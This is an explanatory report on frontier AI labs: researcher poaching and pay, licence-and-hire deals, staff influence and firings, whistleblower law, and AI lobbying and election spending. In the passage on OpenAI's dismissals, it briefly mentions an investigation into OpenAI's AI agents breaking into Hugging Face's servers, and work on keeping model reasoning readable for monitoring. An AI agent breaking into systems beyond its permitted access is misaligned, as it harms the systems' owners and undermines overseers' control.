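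By July 2025 Meta had hired at least 16 scientists and engineers from competitors, ten of them from OpenAI. They included Shengjia Zhao, one of ChatGPT's creators, and Lucas Beyer, a specialist in image models. None of the ten was offered $300 million. Meta also hired Jack Rae from Google, where he had led technical work on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, compared the loss of staff to a burglary and told employees that the company was "recalibrating" pay.

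Two recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, returned to OpenAI after less than a month, *Wired* reported in August. The *Financial Times* reported that Zhao had also threatened to go back, shortly before Meta named him the new lab's chief scientist. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in its research and AI infrastructure teams. It had already broken up the group that built Llama, according to The Next Web.

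Tulloch first refused a huge offer from Meta, then joined in October 2025 on terms that neither side disclosed. InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026) reports that he left for Anthropic in September 2026 to work on making training and inference more efficient. If his package really ran for six years, he gave up most of it by leaving within a year.

The lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out ten months after Meta set up the division. Meta put it into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp but did not release its weights, whereas anyone could download Llama. In July 2026 Meta began charging for a model, at a quarter of Anthropic's price, according to a headline beside 张's article, and later launched an AI agent. The recruiting campaign seems to have made Meta competitive again quickly, but the recruits' contribution is hard to judge because Meta also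 planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI.

### Bonuses, share sales and other attractions

OpenAI responded to Meta partly by offering cash and shares to its existing staff. In August 2025 it reportedly promised about 1,000 researchers and engineers special bonuses of between hundreds of thousands and several million dollars each, payable over two years. That October, current and former staff sold investors about $6.6 billion of shares, valuing the company at $500 billion. Such sales help a private lab keep people who would otherwise have to leave, or wait years for a stock market listing, to turn their shares into cash.

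Amodei said in July 2025 that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers to individuals, because paying one person ten times as much as an equally good colleague would be unfair and would damage the company's culture. He also said that many of his staff had turned Meta down, some without talking to Zuckerberg. Belief in the mission probably helped, but so did the prospect that Anthropic's shares would rise, and staff who stayed did extremely well financially. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), Amodei was warning colleagues by the summer of 2026 that more and more recruits were coming for the money.

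Compute also attracts researchers, who need chips to test their ideas. Zuckerberg's promise of more compute per researcher than any competitor was a recruiting offer as well as a research plan. Recruits will find such promises harder to compare than pay offers, because they can't check in advance how many chips a manager will approve.

California law makes it easier for labs to hire each other's researchers. The state has long refused to enforce non-compete clauses, which bar someone from working for a competitor after leaving, so a researcher can leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic, in the same city, within days. Since 2024 the law has also covered clauses signed in other states.

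British law allows reasonable non-competes. DeepMind has used them in London to stop some departing staff from joining rivals for six to twelve months, on full salary, according to The Next Web. Even with pay, a year away sets a researcher back because the field changes so fast.

Californian employers still have some legal protection, because a departing researcher may take skills to a rival but not confidential files. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying its secrets before taking a job at OpenAI. But labs cannot simply agree not to recruit each other's staff. Apple, Google and other technology companies once had such agreements, which the US Justice Department challenged as illegal in 2010. Four of the companies later paid employees $415 million to settle a lawsuit.

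### Hiring a start-up's leaders without buying the company

A licence-and-hire deal gives a large company much of what it would get by buying a start-up, while the start-up stays legally separate. It usually works like this:

1. The large company and the founders agree on which people will move and which technology the buyer may use.
2. The large company pays the start-up for a licence. It is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up can go on using and selling the technology.
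3. The start-up passes much of the money to its investors and other shareholders, as it would after a sale.
4. The founders and chosen researchers resign and join the large company, which gives them new shares that vest over several years.
5. The remaining staff carry on under a new chief executive, with the start-up's product, its customers and whatever cash is left.

In July 2025, after OpenAI's agreement to buy the AI coding company Windsurf for about $3 billion lapsed, Google hired about 40 of its people, including chief executive Varun Mohan and his co-founder. The deal was worth $2.4 billion and included a non-exclusive licence. According to TechCrunch, investors got about half the money, roughly four times what they had put in. The other half was pay for those who moved, an average of $30 million each, although the founders got a large part of it.

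More than 200 Windsurf employees stayed behind. Those who had joined in the previous year reportedly got nothing from the deal at first, because none of their shares had vested. Even some who went to Google lost their old grants and had to start a new four-year vesting schedule. Three days later Cognition, which makes a rival coding tool, agreed to buy what remained of Windsurf. It promised every employee a payout and let all their shares vest immediately. Within a month it had laid off 30 of them and offered the rest money to leave.

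Meta hired Alexandr Wang from Scale AI by buying $14.3 billion of shares in the company rather than licensing its technology. Scale distributed the money to its shareholders, including staff with vested shares, and they kept their remaining stake in the company. Scale prepared training data for several labs, and Google and OpenAI reportedly reduced their work with it once Meta, a competitor, owned nearly half of it. In July, a month after the deal, Scale cut about 200 jobs, 14% of its staff, so an employee could lose their job soon after receiving a large payment.

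Paying for a founder also does not guarantee that he will stay. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion in a deal with the chatbot company Character.AI that brought back its co-founder Noam Shazeer. He had helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google made him a co-leader of Gemini, but he left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after his return, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026).

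#### How competition authorities have responded

The form of these deals affects whether merger law delays them. In the United States, companies must notify the authorities before large purchases of voting shares or assets and then wait, usually for 30 days. Job offers, non-exclusive licences and non-voting shares generally fall outside that rule. The authorities can challenge a deal later, but by then the team has moved, and no court can order researchers to return to their old employer.

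In March 2024, Microsoft paid about $650 million to license the technology of Inflection, a chatbot start-up, and hire most of its staff. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that taking a team together with its know-how could count as a merger, but cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor. The European Commission also thought such a deal could count as a merger, but dropped the case after a court limited its power to review deals below the usual size thresholds. Germany's competition authority found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for the country's merger rules to apply.

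American authorities have moved more slowly. The Justice Department reportedly began looking at Google's deal with Character.AI in 2025. In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said his agency would examine whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review. Companies evidently still thought the legal risk worth taking, since weeks earlier Nvidia had agreed to pay a reported $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a designer of AI chips, and hire its leaders.

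### Who is moving where

The best-known comparison of staff retention at the labs is out of date, because it predates Meta's campaign and the share offerings of 2026. In May 2025 SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public data, estimated that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff for at least two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic's were to move to OpenAI. The Next Web was still using two of these figures in April 2026.

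Newer data is thinner. About a quarter of the researchers leaving DeepMind went to Anthropic, according to The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026). That newsletter's figure is weak evidence, and a share of departures doesn't show how large a part of DeepMind's staff left. The moves of some well-known people in 2026 are easier to establish:

| Person | From | To | Month |
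|---|---|---|---|
| Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI | Independent work | Anthropic | May |
| Noam Shazeer | Google | OpenAI | June |
| John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for predicting protein structures | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | June |
| Lilian Weng | Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | July |
| Luke Metz | OpenAI | Meta | August |
| Andrew Tulloch | Meta | Anthropic | September |

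Shazeer and Jumper announced their departures within the same week, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*. Weng resigned on 27 July, citing exhaustion, and two days later reports said she was leading OpenAI's research on AI that improves itself, according to 新智元. Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026, and another, Ross Nordeen, later joined Anthropic.

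DeepMind has lost researchers even though Google can afford almost any salary, so pay does not fully explain the departures. *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026) describes months of low morale over late models and defence contracts. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates, which engineers blamed on the company's failure to prioritise AI coding. On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman. The same day, news broke that Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, was leaving with several others.

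Google did not appoint another chief executive for the lab. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its technology chief, now runs daily operations from California and reports to Pichai. Engineers told Nolan that power was moving away from London and that DeepMind was losing its separate identity. Google denied this and said the lab would keep its own leadership and its research freedom. Jumper and two colleagues who had worked with him on protein structures were based in London, so fear of a move to California may have made Anthropic's offers more attractive.

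The share offerings of 2026 could encourage staff to leave or to stay. Employees of SpaceX and Anthropic can now sell their vested shares on the market, subject to temporary limits, and someone who has sold $10 million of shares no longer needs the salary. But unvested shares still give employees a reason to stay, and a high share price makes those shares more expensive for a rival to replace.

Going public also changes what a lab can promise recruits. Anthropic's shares at $83 were worth about 28 times the average price of its employees' options. For a new recruit's shares to rise by the same multiple, the company would have to be worth more than $30 trillion. A younger lab with a much lower valuation can offer a better chance of such a gain, but its recruits are also far more likely to get nothing.

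Palazzolo raised the question on the day of the listing in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, but it is too early to answer it from the first weeks because Anthropic is releasing shares for sale in stages. On the first day, its non-founder directors and its current and former staff could sell up to 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the listing price. Staff and investors can sell about 1.3 billion more in four batches between 15 December and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion can be sold shortly after the company publishes its results for 2026. If the listing causes many employees to leave, most will probably go in 2027.

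## How much power do the labs' own employees have?

Employees have few formal rights in a frontier lab, but the best of them are hard to replace, so the threat of their leaving gives them some influence. Since 2024 staff have made OpenAI drop a contract term that kept former employees quiet, and they probably helped persuade it to support some regulation. They have had much less success stopping contracts and products.

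### The argument from the threat to leave

A venture capitalist made the fullest case for staff power in Brookings' *Researchers United?* (early 2025), arguing that losing staff could kill an AI lab, whereas Airbnb or Snap could find thousands of people to fill most jobs. An AI expert had once guessed that about 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown. One resignation can also lead to more, because the most coveted researchers can recruit other sought-after scientists, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

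Employees' threat to quit works only if they can do the same work for another employer. Enough of them must also want the same thing, because a lab can absorb the loss of five people more easily than the loss of five hundred. And they must be able to afford to lose the shares they would forfeit.

OpenAI's staff met all these conditions in the board crisis of November 2023, when they had jobs waiting at Microsoft, nearly all wanted Sam Altman back, and his return protected the value of their shares. Employees who protest about safety rarely meet them. Staff disagree about how dangerous AI is, a slowdown might lower the share price, and someone who objects to the race between labs can't escape it by joining another lab.

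The Brookings essay concedes that executives control the budgets, that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that others will replace those who resign. It suggests that staff could elect a director or form a works council to advise executives. Anthropic's employees already have one formal power, their part in overruling the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they can't use it against the founders.

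### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and told them they could lose shares they already owned if they refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk. After the news site Vox published the terms, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. It removed the clause from its standard paperwork and released most former staff from it. OpenAI gave up little by dropping the clause, and keeping it would have put off recruits.

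In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Hill reported that six signed anonymously. The signatories wanted AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to support "a culture of open criticism". They also wanted an anonymous way to reach directors and regulators, and protection for employees who went public after other routes had failed. Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories were not illegal.

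### Resignations and dismissals

Safety researchers who resign have rarely got what they wanted. OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left in May 2024. It also closed its AGI Readiness team that October, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for much more capable AI.

Other researchers left over strategy. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) cites current and former employees who said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, was among those who left because of the change. After further resignations that February, Tech Brew (2026) doubted that employees who spoke only vaguely of catastrophe would slow AI development.

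Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years working on pre-training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Within five days his posts had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Coxon left the industry two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026).

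Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Dario Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan to keep building. Anthropic's staff evidently felt free to criticise the company in public. But agreeing about the danger did not settle what to do, because people at every lab fear that a less careful competitor will take the lead if they stop.

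OpenAI has dismissed several safety staff in disputed circumstances. In January 2026 it fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objection to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that the decision was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

On 1 October OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. It said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

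Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that was investigating how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers that summer. Balesni was working with other companies to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

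All three denied leaking to the press. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Even if the company had good grounds, the researchers have a point when they warn that colleagues no longer know what they may tell outside experts.

### The staff letters of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands. The Decoder initially counted nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* put it at nearly a thousand. More than 100 of Google's AI staff separately asked Jeff Dean,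 then its chief scientist, for the same limits.

The letter did not stop OpenAI from making its own deal with the Pentagon. Altman had said publicly that OpenAI would also refuse to allow its models in autonomous weapons, but he was already negotiating, and he announced an agreement hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Nearly 100 OpenAI employees had signed the letter by then or soon after, according to a report in *The Atlantic* relayed by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. That was about 2.5% of OpenAI's staff in late 2025, whereas nearly everyone had signed the letter supporting Altman in 2023. A few days after the announcement, OpenAI added wording against the surveillance of Americans to the contract, following criticism from both the public and staff. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal.

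Google's staff had won a similar dispute before. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

The largest letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the list made that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. That leaves 18 for all other companies, including xAI. The total later reached 1,324, according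 to Willison.

About a tenth of Anthropic's employees signed the letter, which is a lot for a public statement about their employer's main business. But it is a poor test of staff power, because managers wanted it too. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed the idea. Altman said OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In addition, the main request was to the government, so a lab could support the letter without slowing down.

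### What the law protects

Three sets of rules matter most to staff who report dangers:

| | California's SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | A bill, still before Congress in August 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Who it protects | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants |
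| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Substantial and specific dangers, and breaches of federal law | Breaches of EU law |
| Where they can report it | To managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities | To managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress | To the employer or authorities, and in some cases the public |

The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) explains that SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Early drafts would have protected any employee, contractor, director or officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which notes that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Legislators later removed contractors and narrowed the group of employees protected.

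LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California already protected any employee who reports a breach of the law. Labs now have a legal duty to report serious incidents and to avoid false statements about catastrophic risks, so even employees who work on neither safety nor security are protected if they report that their lab has broken these rules.

The recent disputes show the gaps in SB 53. Coxon worked on pre-training, so the law's protection for reports of catastrophic risk probably would not have covered him, and it does not extend to posts on X. The three researchers OpenAI fired did work on safety, but the law does not protect sharing information with an outside evaluator, which is what Korbak believes he was fired for.

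Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025. In June 2026 two of them, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave the protections their best chance of a vote. To be protected, an employee would not have to show that anyone had broken the law, and a lab could not use a confidentiality agreement to punish an employee for a protected report.

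In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill of that name but list several weaknesses. An employee who reports a danger might also have to show that the company "failed to appropriately respond", so a lab could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The bill does not protect outside evaluators, public disclosures or reports that a lab has broken a state AI law. It also does nothing for foreign employees who could lose their visas.

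The whistleblower bill's treatment of shares matters most to well-paid researchers. A whistleblower who wins a case would get double back pay, but the bill doesn't mention equity, and courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares. If a lab illegally fired a researcher with a $400,000 salary and $3 million of unvested shares, and she spent a year out of work, she would be owed $800,000 in back pay but might never recover the shares.

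EU law gives staff more freedom to go public. They can do so if earlier reports led to no action or if the danger to the public is imminent, and an employer accused of retaliation has to prove that it had another reason for the dismissal. But the law only protects people who report breaches, so it does not cover warnings about dangers that are still legal, and a researcher employed in San Francisco may be unable to use it against a Californian employer. DeepMind's London staff fall under British law, which does protect reports that someone's health or safety is at risk.

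### Employees' political donations

Employees also give money to super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Filings to the end of June 2026 show that Public First PAC, which supports AI safety rules, raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave it more than $2 million. Amodei gave $1 million, so if the total includes his donation, other staff may have given only a little over $1 million. Tech workers also backed Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC that had nearly $400,000.

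These sums are small compared with the industry's own spending. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours lighter regulation and has received money from technology executives and investors, had $31.5 million left at the end of June after transferring $20 million to affiliated groups. A sister committee of Public First PAC spent heavily to support Alex Bores, a New York candidate who backs AI safety rules, but he lost to another Democrat.

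Staff may have had more effect by influencing their employer's political giving than by giving their own money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had planned to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers openly criticised. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that he dropped the plan in September. The gift would have been about twelve times what the three labs' employees gave Public First PAC in the quarter.

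### What weakens the threat to leave

Employees can't oppose a decision they don't know about. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had restricted what staff could learn about each other's projects. While it was developing one model, employees cleared to know about the work could discuss it in shared offices only with other cleared colleagues. Labs have good reasons to guard against spies, but the same rules make it harder for a worried researcher to find out whether others share the concern. Secrecy can also leave employees less time to protest, as OpenAI's talks with the Pentagon show.

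Shares give employees a reason to want their lab to grow quickly. An employee with $10 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a delayed model cut the share price by 5%. Anthropic's listing may partly offset this by letting more employees sell enough shares to afford to quit. But even engineers with a lot of stock often worry that their good fortune could end, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

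AI may further weaken the threat of a walkout. AI systems already write most of the code at some labs, so a walkout by ordinary engineers would probably do less damage than in 2023. The few people who choose research directions and check the systems' work may become more valuable for a time. That could shift influence from the staff as a whole to a small group of senior researchers, who are richer and closer to management. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that its business plan centres on building AI that improves AI. If the plan succeeds, the lab will need even its senior researchers less.

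### Which decisions have staff changed?

The strongest evidence that staff have influenced OpenAI is the change to its exit agreements, because the company backed down within days of the terms becoming public. Staff have plausibly influenced its politics too, but that effect is harder to separate from other causes. In 2026 OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Employees told Curi that they had helped move the company away from resisting regulation, and an OpenAI investor said that chief executives must embrace regulation to keep the best researchers. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

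OpenAI attributes its positions to the growing abilities of its models. Curi's sources close to the companies also point to public anger and safety incidents, and say that executives now expect some regulation and want to shape it. All of these gave OpenAI reasons to make the change its researchers wanted, so staff may have sped up a change that the company would have made anyway.

Employees did not stop OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, get its Superalignment team the chips it had been promised, or prevent the company from shifting resources towards ChatGPT. In each case, giving way would have meant losing a customer, giving up computing power or losing ground to rivals. There is also no public example of employees forcing a lab to abandon a frontier model.

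## By what means do labs try to influence regulation?

AI labs lobby officials, comment on draft rules, hire people from government and give governments access to their models. Their executives and some of the companies also fund political campaigns. All of this is legal, and other large industries do the same. But it could lead to regulatory capture, in which regulation shifts towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's.

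### When influence becomes capture

*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, defines capture in much the same way. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, under which capture is any process through which special interests affect what the state does. Every successful lobbying campaign would count as capture under that definition, so the narrower one is better for separating capture from ordinary advocacy.

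Carpenter and Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), argue that anyone who alleges capture should show three things: what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and that the industry deliberately caused this shift. Spending on lobbying shows only that a lab tried to influence policy. A lab can get a rule it wanted without capturing the regulator, if the rule also serves the public. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture doesn't have to involve corruption. Officials may hear from one side so often that they come to see the problem as that side does.

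Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry influences it. These were the channels they mentioned most often:

| Channel | Interviews | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems officials treat as urgent |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying and other direct attempts to persuade |
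| Academic capture | 10 | Funding or employing the researchers whom officials consult |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what officials find out about the technology |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for prestigious companies and people |
| Media capture | 7 | Shaping press coverage |

The experts mainly feared that the industry would get no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals over others. The counts show how many people mentioned each channel but don't measure how well it works. The interviews also took place before the industry's large election groups existed.

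### Lobbying in Washington

Companies that lobby the US federal government have to report every quarter how much they spent and which subjects they raised. The figures below come mainly from two 2026 Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*.

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | Main subjects |
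|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | Children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million | Children's online safety, copyright, chips, training for workers |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | $2.69 million | Education, tax, trade, patents, cloud computing, copyright |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | Export controls, defence procurement, cybersecurity, AI safety standards |
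| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million | Export controls |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | Copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy |

The first-quarter figures for Microsoft and Nvidia are from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Its figure for Alphabet, Google's parent, is $4.1 million for the same quarter, which probably includes Alphabet companies other than Google.

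The two independent labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, still spend much less on lobbying than Meta, but their spending has grown much faster. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and more than four times as much a year later. OpenAI's total rose from $560,000 to $1 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026. That is almost the same as the $5.8 million it spent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

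OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by POGO, a government watchdog. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the figures in the table add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, so the growth rate is more useful than the total. If the companies' own figures also rose by 23%, their third-quarter total was about $5.4 million.

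Some of Anthropic's lobbying was a response to government decisions about the company itself. Early in 2026 it talked to lawmakers about defence procurement and "acceptable use policy", the subjects of its dispute with the Pentagon. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company took its models offline and tried to negotiate. By the third quarter the labs were also lobbying on antitrust, perhaps partly because a joint slowdown of the kind their staff called for in July could count as an illegal agreement between competitors.

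These are small sums for the companies. Anthropic's lobbying spending in the second quarter equals about 22 minutes of its revenue for that period. But the money buys a lot of contact with Congress. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet had 88 and Meta had 86. By the second quarter the six companies had 324, according to the campaign group Issue One.

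Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) estimated that lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Trade associations also lobby. The Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier.

The filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but not its positions, so a company that lists "AI safety standards" may want stricter standards or none. They also exclude lobbying of state governments, and executives who spend less than a fifth of their time on lobbying don't have to register, however powerful they are. These omissions matter most for xAI. Its sister company X spent only $190,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter, but Elon Musk gave more than $250 million to help elect Donald Trump and other Republicans in 2024, then worked in the White House until May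 2025.

### How the election groups work

A super PAC may not give money to candidates or plan its advertising with them, and it must name its donors. A non-profit that campaigns on an issue usually doesn't have to name its donors. It can also give money to a super PAC, whose filings then show only the non-profit's name. The two largest AI political networks each have one super PAC that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

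Leading the Future supports lighter regulation and federal preemption, in which one national set of AI rules would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The filings list the Brockmans as the donors, though some reports call OpenAI itself a backer.

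The network said it had raised $125 million in 2025 and more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But in June, the public radio station WYSU (2026) put the figure at just over $75 million. The network's totals include money raised by affiliated groups and probably some that donors had promised but not yet paid.

The **Public First** network wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless adequate federal rules replace them. Anthropic has given its non-profit, Public First Action, $40 million in two equal payments in February and July 2026. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stipulated that its money could not be used on elections. But Axios found that the non-profit gave nearly $10 million to the network's Democratic super PAC between April and June. Public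 First Action has other donors and need not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whose money that was. Even if Anthropic's money paid only for other work, it would have freed more of the other donors' money for elections.

The two networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. Both support some rules, including protections for children online, and they disagree most about preemption, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat.

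Meta's groups are separate from both networks. Built In's *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI's Future* names one for California, and *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections across the country. Most of Meta's money is therefore not counted in the congressional totals. State races suit a company that wants to avoid state laws, and they cost less than races for Congress.

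### Advertisements that don't mention AI

Leading the Future's Republican arm, American Mission, spent about $372,000 in Texas on an advertisement that called the congressional candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement did not mention AI but referred to investing in technology to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination. In Utah, the network's Democratic arm, Think Big, praised Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA". Koltai (2026) found both messages while analysing more than 300 online video campaigns for *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*.

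This is sensible advertising, because primary voters usually care more about party loyalty than about AI policy. But it means a network can help elect someone without persuading any voters that its policy is right. Unlike the candidate, most voters don't know who paid for the ads.

The money can also be hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. The network did not respond to questions about it.

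### The races of 2026

The AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to the writer Molly White's tracker, cited by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, uses another tracker that puts the total at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from groups favouring light regulation and $44.4 million from those favouring more. The head of one safety group told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That was wrong about these elections, though Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent.

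| Race | Main spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores; $15 million to $19 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $3.2 million to $4.8 million from Leading the Future for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 from Leading the Future for Aaron Flint, a Republican | Flint lost |
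| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, in her primary; $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance against her in November | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in his primary | Marques lost in November |

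The figures for North Carolina, Colorado and Alabama are from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Estimates for the two largest races vary because trackers count different groups and use different dates.

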